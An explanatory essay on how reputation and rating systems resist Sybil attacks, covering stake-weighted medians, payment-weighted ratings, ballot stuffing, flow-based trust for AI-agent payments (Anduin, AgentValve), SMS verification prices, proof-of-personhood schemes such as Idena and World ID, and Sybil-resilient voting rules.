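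Lui and Sun's figures don't show whether validators with more stake judge better. They found a correlation of 0.45 to 0.65 between validators' stake and how well their scores matched the consensus. Large validators help set that consensus, so some agreement would appear even if they judged no better than others. Miners' stake had almost no correlation with the trust scores validators gave them, but miners are the people being rated.

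Concentrated stake also weakens the median's guarantee when every rater is honest. If one rater has 60 per cent of the stake on an item, that rater's rating alone determines the score.

### Items with little stake

The weighted median's guarantee depends on the stake behind each item, just as the ordinary median's depends on the number of honest ratings. A site may hold $100 million in total stake but have only $500 of honest stake on a particular seller. Borrowing $500 to match it for a day costs 7 cents, hardly more than the 5.5 cents that one rating cost in gas on Ethereum.

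The site could refuse to publish a score until an item has a minimum stake, but many items would then have no score. *Three fixes, three new attacks* describes a similar choice for blockchains when voters are absent. If a decision requires two thirds of all registered weight, the chain stops when too few voters take part. If it requires two thirds of the weight present, an attacker who can make honest voters appear absent can win with a minority. On a rating site, most raters are absent for any given item, because each knows only a few items.

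*Astraea* (2018), a design for a voting service, avoids this weakness by assigning staked voters to questions at random. An attacker therefore cannot concentrate on the question with the least stake, and needs a large share of the whole pool. With 11 equal votes on a question and honest voters who are always right, an attacker who holds a quarter of the pool wins a given question about 3.4 per cent of the time. With 101 votes, the chance is less than one in a million. Random assignment works for questions that any voter can look up, such as who won an election. A customer review has to come from someone who has bought from the seller, so a site cannot assign reviewers at random.

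## Tying ratings to payments

A site can require an account to pay for an item before rating it, instead of requiring a deposit that locks up honest raters' money. Honest customers spend nothing extra, but a stranger with 50 new accounts has to place 50 orders before all of them can rate. The rule works only where the site can see the payments. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the ERC-8004 registries, more than 98 per cent of ratings carry neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

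### Buying from a competitor and buying from oneself

The rule protects sellers fairly well against false bad ratings. Suppose the seller's seven honest customers each paid $100. A competitor needs seven false ratings to control the median, and each now requires a $100 order. The competitor pays the seller $700, although it can recover some of that by using or reselling the goods.

False praise is much cheaper because the seller is on both sides of the sale. A seller who opens seven customer accounts and spends $700 at their own shop gets the money back, minus the site's commission. At 10 per cent, the seven ratings cost $70, and the seller doesn't have to ship anything. If the shop also sells a $1 item and all its ratings count equally, seven ratings cost 70 cents.

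The site can stop this last trick by weighting each rating by the amount paid. The seller then has to match the $700 that honest customers spent, however many orders it places, and again loses $70 in commission. As with stake, extra accounts add no weight. A false majority costs the commission rate times honest sales, so a lower commission gives weaker protection.

A fixed fee per payment gives almost no protection, even when ratings are weighted by the amount paid. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of payments between AI agents by the research arm of the payments company Circle, describes the cost of a false payment on a blockchain. A payment between two addresses with the same owner costs only the transaction fee, whatever the amount, while a payment to anyone else costs the amount plus the fee. The paper reports an average fee of 1.7 cents. A seller with $700 can therefore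 match all the honest sales with one payment to their own shop, for 1.7 cents. A seller with only $7 can do the same by sending it round 100 times, for $1.70.

### When ballot stuffing pays

Economists call self-rating through false sales "ballot stuffing." If one more good rating lets a seller charge d more on each of N expected later sales, a false sale with a fee of F is profitable when N × d is greater than F.

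Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran an experiment on eBay to measure how much a good record is worth. They worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards, who opened seven new seller accounts that looked unrelated to the dealer and to each other. The dealer made up pairs of postcard sets of equal value and, over 12 weeks, auctioned one set of each pair from the established account and the other from a new one. The established account's prices were 8.1 per cent higher on average. Zeckhauser estimated that this meant 12 to 13 per cent more profit, according to Harvard Magazine's *Integrity Has Its Price*.

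The dealer's record was genuine, but suppose a seller could produce an equally convincing one with 100 false sales at $20 each. At a commission of 10 per cent, the false sales would cost $200. A premium of 8.1 per cent on 1,000 later sales at $20 would bring in $1,620. To remove the profit, the site would have to charge $16.20 on each $20 sale, and honest sellers would have to pay that too. A seller with only 100 later sales would earn $162 from the premium, less than the $200 commission, so ballot stuffing appeals most to sellers who expect to sell a lot.

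*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* presents a model of eBay in which better sellers gain more from buying a reputation, which they do by collecting good feedback as customers before they start to sell. The model also predicts that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave, and perhaps to return under a new name. Sales and feedback data from eBay broadly fitted these predictions. A competent seller can therefore have a purchased record, but the feedback in it still does not describe anything that seller has sold.

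Sellers on Amazon and other large marketplaces also buy ratings from real customers, whom they recruit in private online groups. The customers order the product with their own money, give it five stars and get the price back through a separate payment, sometimes with a bonus. On a $20 item the seller might lose $3 in commission, $6 in goods and $5 in bonus, or $14 per rating. This costs more than a sale to oneself, but the customer, the parcel and the payment are all real, and the site cannot see the refund. In another method, called brushing, the seller sends a cheap or empty parcel to a stranger's address to create a delivery record, then writes the review from an account in the stranger's name.

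### Why a score needs a starting point

A site could analyze the whole pattern of payments, as search engines analyze links between web pages, and give high scores to providers whose customers are themselves well connected. But an attacker can defeat any such method that treats all accounts alike.

Suppose the market has 1,000 honest accounts. An attacker opens another 1,000 and makes them pay each other in the same pattern as the honest ones. Swapping every honest account with its copy leaves the overall pattern unchanged, so a score that depends only on the pattern must give each copy the same value as its original. The copy of the top-scoring provider therefore ties for first place. The fake payments cost the attacker only fees, because they all go between the attacker's own accounts. The same mirror-image construction defeats every robust average at 50 per cent contamination, using scores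 instead of payments.

A reputation function is symmetric if renaming the accounts doesn't change their scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. Loiseau's lecture notes (2016), in *Network Economics*, give a stronger result that no symmetric function can protect its ranking even against an attacker limited to one extra account.

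Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. These start from a particular participant, such as the reader of the score. The attacker can copy the reader's account too, but the reader knows which account is real and trusts only the people it has dealt with.

### What a flow can limit

One way to measure trust from the reader's position is to treat it as a flow through a network of accounts. Each link has a capacity, such as the amount one account has paid another. The maximum flow from the reader to a provider is the most that can pass between them without exceeding any link's capacity. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the two. All the flow has to cross every cut, so it cannot exceed the total capacity of any cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut.

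An attacker's false accounts all lie behind the few links that honest accounts have to them. These links form a cut, so no false account can receive more flow than the links can carry together, however large the payments behind the cut. Several older systems apply this limit. Prost mentions Advogato, which used a flow from trusted members to limit the number of malicious accounts it could accept. SumUp collected votes as flow through a trust network. If each vote needs one unit of capacity to reach the counter, 1,000 false accounts behind a cut with a capacity of 20 can deliver at most 20 votes.

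When each account has its own score, however, the cut limits each score but not their sum. Suppose Ben has done five hours of work for Ann, who uses maximum flow to decide whom to help. Ben invents Sam and reports that Sam did five hours of work for him. The flow from Ann through Ben to Sam is 5, the same as Ben's own. Ben can invent 100 Sams, each with a score of 5. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out this weakness of maximum flow in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. They measure an attacker's profit as the sum of the false accounts' scores, so the same five hours of work would give Ben a profit of 500 with 100 Sams, or 50,000 with 10,000.

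Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the sybil-proofness of accounting mechanisms*, argued that any reasonable rule will give Sam some credit, even if it starts from the reader. Suppose an honest newcomer, Cara, does enough work for Ben. A rule that gives any credit for indirect work gives Cara a positive score, and Ann will help her. Sam's position in the network is the same as Cara's would be, so the rule has to treat him the same way, and Ann helps him even though he has done no work for anyone. Seuken and Parkes concluded that an attacker can consume work without contributing any.

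Stannat and colleagues object that Ben really did work for Ann, and that if this work counts as part of what the attacker put in, the attacker's return in the argument is no longer infinite. They report that Seuken and Parkes accepted this. It is then useful to ask how quickly an attacker's gain grows with its honest dealings. A rule that lets every new Sam bring in more for the same five hours is worse than one that limits what all the Sams can bring in together.

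Maximum flow also allows some manipulation of ranks. Suppose the reader trusts Ben with 5 and Dora with 1, and Ben trusts Dora with 5. Dora's flow is 6 and Ben's is 5. If Ben withdraws his trust, Dora's flow falls to 1 and Ben moves into first place without gaining any score. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as safe against Sybil attacks on scores but unsafe against attacks on ranks, while Stannat and colleagues class maximum flow as safe against both. Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, as safe against both. It ranks accounts by the length of the shortest path from the reader, and an account that blocks its own outgoing links can hurt only accounts that were already further away. On a blockchain, Ben could not erase a payment, although it would eventually drop out of a score that counts only recent payments.

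### The three ratings in Anduin

Ramji and colleagues built Anduin to rank providers for AI agents that pay through x402. They collected records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent. Anduin uses the payments as evidence, so nobody has to submit a rating.

For each buyer, Anduin starts with known providers, the ones the buyer has already paid. It then finds co-users, the other buyers who have paid those providers, and candidates, the new providers that the co-users have paid. Every route therefore has three links, from the buyer to a known provider, then to a co-user, then to a candidate. In the simplest version, a link's capacity is the money paid along it in the last 90 days.

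Simpler rules on the same network are easy to cheat. If a candidate's score is the number of its co-users, an attacker can add a false co-user with two tiny payments, one to a known provider and one to the attacker's own candidate. If the score is the total that co-users have paid the candidate, a single false co-user can inflate it by making a tiny payment to a known provider and then a huge one to the attacker's candidate, which costs the attacker only a fee.

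Ramji and colleagues compare Anduin's three variants on a small example. A buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 each to the known provider and a candidate, and a second co-user has paid $1 to each.

The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow. The co-users could pass on $9 between them, but only $4 can leave the buyer, so the candidate scores 4. Any other candidate with enough support also scores 4, so the buyer cannot tell these candidates apart.

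The sum rating lets each co-user draw on the buyer's $4 separately. The first co-user contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, so the candidate scores 5. The first co-user's other $4 still adds nothing to the score.

The amplified rating multiplies the buyer's capacity by the number of co-users who have paid both the known provider and the candidate. With two such co-users, the total capacity is $8, which they can share as they like, so the candidate scores 8.

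### A rating cannot exceed the attacker's spending

Suppose an attacker spends m dollars at the buyer's known providers, through any number of false accounts. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's own provider cannot score more than m under any of the three ratings.

A cut argument shows that the flow rating of the attacker's provider is at most m. By assumption, no honest buyer has paid that provider, so every route to it passes through a false co-user that has paid a known provider. The links from known providers to false co-users have a total capacity of m, which the attacker can increase only by paying honest companies more. Amplification increases only the capacity of the links that leave the buyer, so the same cut limits the amplified rating to m. Under the sum rating, each co-user contributes at most what it has paid to known providers, so the false co-users together contribute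 at most m.

In the example, an attacker can match the honest candidate's flow rating by spending $4 but cannot exceed it by spending more. Exceeding the sum rating takes a little over $5, split between two accounts because each can contribute at most 4. Exceeding the amplified rating takes a little over $8, split among three accounts.

However, the m dollars buy real services, so an attacker that needs web searches or can resell them recovers some of the cost.

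### The test on 813 buyers

To test accuracy, Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from payments made in the 90 days up to 21 June 2026, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 paid an established provider they had never used before. The average buyer had 381 candidates to rank, so a random guess would be right about once in 381 attempts.

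To find the cost of an attack, they added a hostile provider and as many false buyers as it needed, then calculated the least money that would put that provider first on a buyer's list of candidates. The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in all.

| Rating | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost with the largest buyer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-user spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | not reported |
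| Co-user count | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

The amplified rating is almost as accurate as counting co-users and costs 23 times as much to attack. The flow rating predicts poorly because it produces ties for 78 per cent of buyers. Ranking providers by total usage gets first place right for only 3.7 per cent of buyers. Overtaking the most popular provider in that ranking takes 12.8 million false payments, or $217,539, but a place in the top 25 costs only $310.

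The $8,259 is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers spent, but the ratio can be much lower for an individual buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 per cent. The attacker only has to overtake the best honest candidate, whose score depends on what co-users have spent. If few co-users support that candidate, the buyer's own large budget does not raise the candidate's score by much.

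An attacker can also use the same spending many times. A payment to a popular provider counts for every buyer who uses that provider, which helps explain why attacking all 813 lists together cost about $10 per list. The theorem limits each provider's score separately, so a false buyer that has paid an honest provider $8 can then pay $8 to each of ten providers the attacker owns. All ten can have the same score for a total cost of $8 plus fees, so a buyer who skips the first nine because they look doubtful and picks the tenth is no safer.

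Whether the attack is profitable depends on which buyers it attracts. If all 813 buyers each tried the new provider once at the median price of one cent, the attacker would take in about $8. An attacker who targets the largest buyer would break even by diverting only 2.3 per cent of that buyer's past spending.

Accuracy here means predicting the next purchase, which is different from finding a good provider. Just over half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data have only one payment between them. A customer who felt cheated and never came back looks the same in the record as one who needed the service once.

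Ramji and colleagues also tried other ways to measure the strength of a link. Three of them made the amplified rating more accurate than using dollars plus fees, which gave the 22.8 per cent in the table, but all three make an attack easier.

Counting payments instead of dollars gives 23.5 per cent, but it lets an attacker strengthen a link with payments of a fraction of a cent. Taking the logarithm of the dollars gives 23.6 per cent. The logarithm reduces a $100 payment to 4.6 units but barely reduces a ten-cent payment, so 49 accounts paying ten cents each can match the $100 payment for $4.90 plus fees. Taking the square root of stake has the same problem.

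Counting the days on which a buyer paid gives the best result, 25.5 per cent. Ramji and colleagues left it out of their cost estimates because faking a day of payment requires a fee and a day's wait, which they could not express in dollars. But the wait applies to each account separately, so under the sum and amplified ratings, 100 false buyers who each pay once on the same afternoon count for as much as one who pays on 100 days.

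### If the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers, but an attacker can try to become one by running a cheap, decent service. For example, if the buyer has paid $1 to such a service, eight Sybil buyers can each pay $1 to it and $1 to the provider the attacker wants to promote. The attacker keeps all 16 payments, so the attack costs 16 fees, or 27 cents, and gives the promoted provider a sum or amplified rating of 8. The flow rating resists this attack better because at most the buyer's own $1 can flow through the corrupt provider. It therefore offers the strongest protection, but its ties make it the least accurate.

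The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider. The justification is that such a payment would reflect real service, but it may equally reflect an earlier fraud. If honest co-users have paid the provider h dollars, the same cut gives a limit of m + h, so payments from past victims can help the attacker attract new ones. Refunds have the same effect. A real co-user with a long record at honest providers can pay the attacker's provider $8 and get it back privately, as recruited Amazon reviewers do, so the attacker pays only the fee and a bonus.

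Finally, a buyer with no history has no known providers and gets no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting such buyers on a vetted list. One payment produces a first set of candidates, but some good providers take longer to appear. Even with 90 days of data, 9.3 per cent of the buyers tested went on to choose a provider that was not among their candidates. New providers have no rating until a co-user pays them, which is another form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

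### Limiting the money at risk

An attacker who buys a high ranking does less harm if the people who trust it cannot lose much. Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces, computed the maximum flow between buyer and seller for each purchase and treated the purchase as risky if the flow was smaller than the price. It also set aside the capacity behind a purchase until the outcome was known, and cancelled that capacity if the buyer reported fraud.

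AgentValve, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, adapts this to AI agents that pay each other on a blockchain. Each link has a capacity, which is the amount one agent trusts another with, and a payment goes through only if paths with enough free capacity connect the two agents. In the paper's example, A and C are honest and B is an attacker with four Sybil identities. A and C each have one link of capacity 10 to B's side. These two links form a cut of 20, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk with B and its Sybils combined. B can raise the capacity between its own accounts to 1,000 without changing this limit.

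Reservation makes the limit apply to the total. Suppose two honest agents each try to pay a different Sybil 15. A plain maximum-flow test would pass both payments, since each is below 20. AgentValve reserves capacity for the first 15, which leaves only 5, so the contract refuses the second payment. This removes the weakness that let Ben earn a full score for every Sam.

If the buyer's verdict is good, AgentValve then releases the reserved capacity and adds the price to the buyer's direct link with the seller. If the verdict is neutral, it only releases the capacity, and if the verdict is bad, it destroys the capacity. If B cheats every time and the victims report it, honest agents lose at most 20 before the cut has no capacity left. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the cut, whereas it grew in proportion to the number of identities under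 rules that counted every account's feedback equally.

Capacity first comes from TrustRoots, a set of accounts that AgentValve assumes to be honest. A new provider can buy a link from one of them for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so a cheat who pays $10 can take at most $10 through it. Good service is a cheaper way to gain capacity, because a provider that delivers a $10 service keeps the profit and also gains $10 of trust, which it can later abuse.

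The limit also holds only at any one moment. If buyers do not notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, AgentValve treats their silence as a neutral verdict and releases the capacity, and B can take another 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such losses can repeat. A longer deadline gives buyers more time but also locks up the capacity used by honest payments for longer.

Attackers can also pose as buyers, pay honest providers through chains of honest agents, and then report fraud, which destroys capacity on every link of the chain. They must first earn trust by paying honest agents, and AgentValve limits the length of a chain. With a maximum of ten links, each dollar they spend this way can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest agents. This figure doesn't include refunds, so the attackers' real expense may be lower.

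Shorter chains would reduce this damage but would block more honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tested payments of up to about $12 on a network built from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. AgentValve accepted 13 per cent of the payments when each could use only one chain of at most two links, and 50 per cent when each could use up to eight chains of up to ten links. Another 44 per cent were impossible under any limits, because the network did not have enough capacity between the two agents. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment went through under the looser limits.

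On Ethereum, approving a payment between two directly linked agents costs 4 to 21 cents, depending on the gas price. That is little to pay to protect a $12 payment, but the median x402 payment is one cent.

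## Verified identity and limits per person

Stake and payments make attackers pay for false weight, but neither shows how many people are behind the ratings. A site could check this directly by verifying that raters are different people and limiting each person to a fixed number of accounts. An attacker who wanted more accounts would have to use other people's identities and pay what those people charge.

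### Why strangers cannot prove they are distinct

Checking that each account belongs to a different person requires an authority that the site trusts, such as a passport office. Douceur argued that nothing else can replace this authority, even under conditions that favour honest participants, where every message arrives. Without an authority, participants can judge whether two identities have different owners only by testing them or by relying on identities they have already accepted.

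A useful test of whether two identities have different owners is a task too big for one owner to do for both at once. Douceur considers three such tests. The tester can accept only replies that arrive within a short time, which strains the attacker's bandwidth. It can give each identity a large amount of random data to store and later ask for samples. Or it can set each identity a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing.

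A test of computing power has to be easy enough for the slowest honest phone, so an attacker with 1,000 times that phone's power can pass as 1,000 identities. Participants must also all take the test at the same time. If a site instead sets each newcomer a one-minute puzzle on arrival, a single phone can solve one after another and create 1,440 identities a day. Storage tests can avoid this, because the site can keep asking for samples of the stored data and expel any identity that has discarded it. But honest participants then have to give up most of their storage for as long as they stay.

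Vouching lets an attacker create even more false identities. Suppose a site accepts any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who has passed the direct test ten times can then vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one slow phone can exploit the rule if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, it can present one identity to the first ten, another to the next ten, and so on, until it has 100 identities with ten honest vouchers each. If the other 100 members of a group have one identity each, this attacker holds half of the group's identities.

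Tests and vouching would work if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone ran their tests at the same time, and the required number of vouchers exceeded the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur thought no large network could meet these conditions. Puzzles still take an attacker some effort, which was enough for DSybil but would not be enough for a median.

Douceur also noticed that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. One file-storage network identified computers by their network addresses, so it relied on the organisation that hands out those addresses. Websites that ask new users for a phone number rely on phone companies in the same way.

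### What a limit per person restores

Suppose an authority verifies people, and a site allows each person k accounts. Let p be the price of using someone else's credential, which is the proof of identity that the authority issues. An attacker with a budget of B can then add at most

m = kB/p

false ratings to an item, besides the k from their own accounts. If only W people are willing to sell, there is a second ceiling of kW, whatever the budget.

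The median's guarantee therefore holds again whenever kB/p is smaller than n, the number of honest ratings. A site still has to make an assumption, but it can look up the price of credentials.

Suppose an item has 200 honest ratings with a standard deviation of half a star, and each person may have one account. An attacker with $500 can do the following at different prices:

| Price of a credential | False ratings for $500 | Contamination fraction | Shift in the median | Cost of 200 false ratings |
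|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5,000 | 96% | attacker chooses | $20 |
| $1 | 500 | 71% | attacker chooses | $200 |
| $5 | 100 | 33% | 0.34 stars | $1,000 |
| $30 | 16 | 7% | 0.05 stars | $6,000 |
| $100 | 5 | 2% | 0.02 stars | $20,000 |

If the site allows five accounts per person, the $30 credentials yield 80 false ratings instead of 16. Honest ratings barely increase, because honest customers rarely rate the same item from several accounts. If only 120 people are willing to sell their credentials and each may have one account, an attacker cannot move the median by more than 0.42 stars, whatever the budget.

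In practice, the price of an approved key rises as the cheapest sellers run out. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring a system by what an attacker pays for a second, third and nth key. Ideally, the first key would be free and the second infinitely expensive.

An attacker can use the same credentials to rate many items, as with ordinary accounts. For $6,000, an attacker could buy 200 credentials at $30 each and control the median of every item with fewer than 200 honest ratings. If the attacker targeted 1,000 such items, the cost would be $6 per item. A site can prevent this by also limiting how many ratings each person may submit in a month.

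### What a phone number costs

The most common check is a code sent by text message. There is a large market for passing it, in which vendors run farms of SIM cards and sell the codes that arrive on them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy (2025)*, published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and compute prices from a few of the larger ones, weighted by each vendor's stock of verifications.

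The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average verification prices for the year to July 2025. The last column shows the cost of 200 verifications, enough to match the honest ratings in the example.

| Country or platform | Average price | 200 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $986 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $648 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $204 |
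| United States | $0.26 | $52 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $24 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $20 |
| Shopify | $0.08 | $16 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $16 |

Phone numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. But if a site accepts numbers from any country, attackers can buy the cheapest ones.

When the researchers bought verifications for American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of those from one large vendor worked, compared with over 90 per cent from another. At the average American price, and if buyers also pay for failures, a working verification would cost about $1.24 at the first vendor's success rate and at most 29 cents at the second's. Platforms can often recognise the virtual numbers that some vendors use, but find it much harder to tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

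Vendors also hold millions of verifications for Britain and the United States, so supply is no obstacle. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, which would hardly deter a political campaign. After Russia banned registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

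### Stronger credentials

Some groups already have an authority that can vouch for their members. In the hospital experiment, Tertulino and colleagues also tested a gate that admitted only hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board. The gate rejected every unauthorised submission. Even when Sybils made up 60 per cent of participants, a share at which the median had failed, the model performed as well as it had without an attack.

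The gate gave no protection against licensed hospitals that deliberately inverted their own records. Applying the median after the gate dealt with both attacks, because the gate kept dishonest participants to a minority that the median can tolerate. The checks lengthened training by about one per cent on a local test machine.

Customers have no licensing board, but a government could fill a similar role. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes credentials that prove only that the holder is a person. The issuer gives each eligible person at most one. For example, a state might give one to each holder of a tax number. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

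Each website receives a different pseudonym from the same credential. If a person tries to open a second account on one site, the pseudonym matches the first and the site can refuse. Sites cannot link their pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help. A site can therefore ban a dishonest rater permanently without learning who they are. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or forge strong cryptography.

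The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people can choose between, say, a government document and a biometric scan. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers and cannot tell which ones belong to the same person, one person may be able to open five accounts, so k is 5.

The best-known biometric system is World ID, from a project that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not enrolled before. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that by October 2026 people in those countries could download the app, but still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human. The project also opened a service that checks participants in Zoom calls, and offered to place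 Orbs in employers' offices. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, notes that the project had not yet named a bank as a customer for its new banking products.

### Verified people for hire

A credential that is impossible to forge may still be easy to rent. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019 and verified people without documents or scans. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. This nearly met two of Douceur's conditions, because people differ much less than computers in how many puzzles they can solve, and everyone took the test at once.

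Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, report that bots failed to create false accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, and estimate that even exceptional puzzle solvers could maintain only two or three. They warn that newer AI models may be able to solve the puzzles.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing this money destroyed the account. A seller could take the buyer's payment and immediately withdraw the locked money, so buying an account was risky.

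Operators recruited people to take the test each time and kept the keys to their accounts. Members earned $2 to $14 per period for about half an hour's work, and operators passed on at most part of it. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled about 40 per cent of the accounts, or roughly 6,000, and three of them controlled 19 per cent. Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred this control from transactions, such as accounts that acted at the same moment and sent all their earnings to one address. There was photographic evidence of children taking the test for one Egyptian operator. Some account owners may have knowingly agreed to the arrangement.

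Renting 200 such people for one period would cost $2,800 at $14 each, or $400 at $2 each. Idena's designers had solved the problem of automated accounts, but 6,000 verified humans still did what a few operators wanted.

In March 2021, Idena reduced the operators' votes by letting accounts join a declared pool. The operator no longer had to run separate software for each account, but the whole pool got a single vote. Within about a year, pools of more than 15 accounts held 61 per cent of the accounts and 2.4 per cent of the votes. The operators accepted this because they mainly wanted the rewards. Someone who rents accounts to submit false ratings wants the votes, so they would have no reason to declare the accounts.

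People have also sold World IDs. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a Chinese outlet's report that people in China were buying iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company behind World ID replied that the sellers were passing on verified IDs, not iris scans. It had detected several hundred cases of fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. In EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*, an investigator still listed the black market for verified accounts among the project's main weaknesses.

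A site can make identities more expensive to rent by checking that the owner is present. World's Zoom service compares the image from the Orb with a live selfie and the video of the call. A check lasts 24 hours by default, although an employer can extend it to 30 days. If a rating site required the same check, people who rented out their credentials would have to show their faces repeatedly, whereas an Idena member could hand over a key once.

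### Voting when some voters are false

Verification leaves some Sybils in place, but a community that knows roughly how many can adjust its voting rule. Suppose members vote on a change, such as removing a seller from the site, and a share σ of all voters are Sybils. Shahaf and colleagues wanted a rule that provides safety, meaning Sybils cannot force a change that most honest voters oppose, and liveness, meaning honest voters can make a change they all want.

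If everyone votes, a change requires more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the votes, where σ is the fraction of voters who are Sybils. If all the Sybils vote yes, the honest yes votes must still exceed 1/2 + σ/2 − σ = (1 − σ)/2, which is half of the honest voters. If all the Sybils vote no, the honest voters can pass a change together only if 1 − σ is greater than 1/2 + σ/2, so σ must be less than one third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice (2017)* reports the same limit.

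Low turnout makes it harder to protect a vote from Sybils. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) solves this by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose a group of 1,000 has 100 Sybils, 300 honest members who don't vote, and 600 honest members who do, and the method adds 400 imaginary votes against a proposed change. If all the Sybils vote yes, the change passes only if more than 450 honest members also vote yes. That is a majority of all 900 honest members, even if every absent one would have voted no. If all the Sybils vote no, the 600 honest voters can still pass the change by all voting yes, because there are only 500 no votes.

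This works as long as 3σ + 2μ is less than 1, where μ is the share of all members who are honest but absent. In other words, the honest voters who turn out must outnumber the absent ones plus twice the Sybils. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. Beyond this limit, Sybils can vote so that two different electorates look the same, even though the change is right for one and wrong for the other.

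If the voters are a random sample of the honest members, the absent members would have voted in about the same proportions. The condition then relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, so honest voters need only outnumber Sybils by more than two to one. In the example, 100 imaginary no votes are enough, one to cancel each Sybil.

Meir and colleagues mention a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part. With some 59,000 people absent, no rule could guarantee both properties without assuming that turnout was random. Under that assumption, the 4,800 voters could have withstood nearly 2,400 Sybils. Most members of a rating site likewise never rate a given item, but random turnout is a doubtful assumption there because delighted and angry customers are probably more likely than others to leave a rating.

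The number of imaginary votes depends on σ, which cannot be determined from the ballots. But a site that can verify people can estimate σ by checking a random sample of members. The estimate stays useful only if false identities are hard enough to create that an attacker cannot add thousands between checks.

### Exclusion, privacy and the power of issuers

People who lack the right documents or live far from an Orb cannot get verified. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy (2020)* objects that digital identity leaves people open to exclusion, theft and coercion, and argues that everyone should have a right to participate that does not depend on identity. Its proposals include pseudonym parties, gatherings where each attendee receives one anonymous token.

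Accepting more issuers lets more people in, but it also raises k. A site can instead let unverified people rate under a shared limit like Solidago's. With 200 verified raters, that formula gives all unverified raters a combined weight of 22, so attackers without credentials can hold at most 10 per cent of the total weight.

Biometric systems must also satisfy privacy regulators. Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, as the World project was then called, to delete the data it had collected, because the project had obtained consent by offering tokens. The Philippine regulator made a similar finding and ordered the project to stop, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called its collection of images "unnecessary and excessive", according to Torpey. The company now keeps the signed image on the user's phone. Personhood credentials avoid much of this difficulty because they need no biometrics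 and cannot be used to track people across websites. But this privacy also helps people who rent out their credentials, because a site that bans one cannot warn other sites about it.

If an issuer is corrupt or someone steals its signing key, an attacker can create new identities at will. The proof that Tertulino and colleagues give for their gate assumes that neither happens. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of such systems, calls this the question of who verifies the verifier. With several issuers, no single one can shut a person out, but an attacker needs to corrupt only the weakest. A site could reduce this risk by capping the total weight of each issuer's raters.

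### Agents with a person behind them

An AI agent cannot visit an Orb or pass an identity check, so its credential has to come from a person. In 2026, World launched a test version of AgentKit, a toolkit that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove that a unique human is behind it (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). Users can now link Claude Code and Codex, among other common agents (Unchained, *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI agents*).

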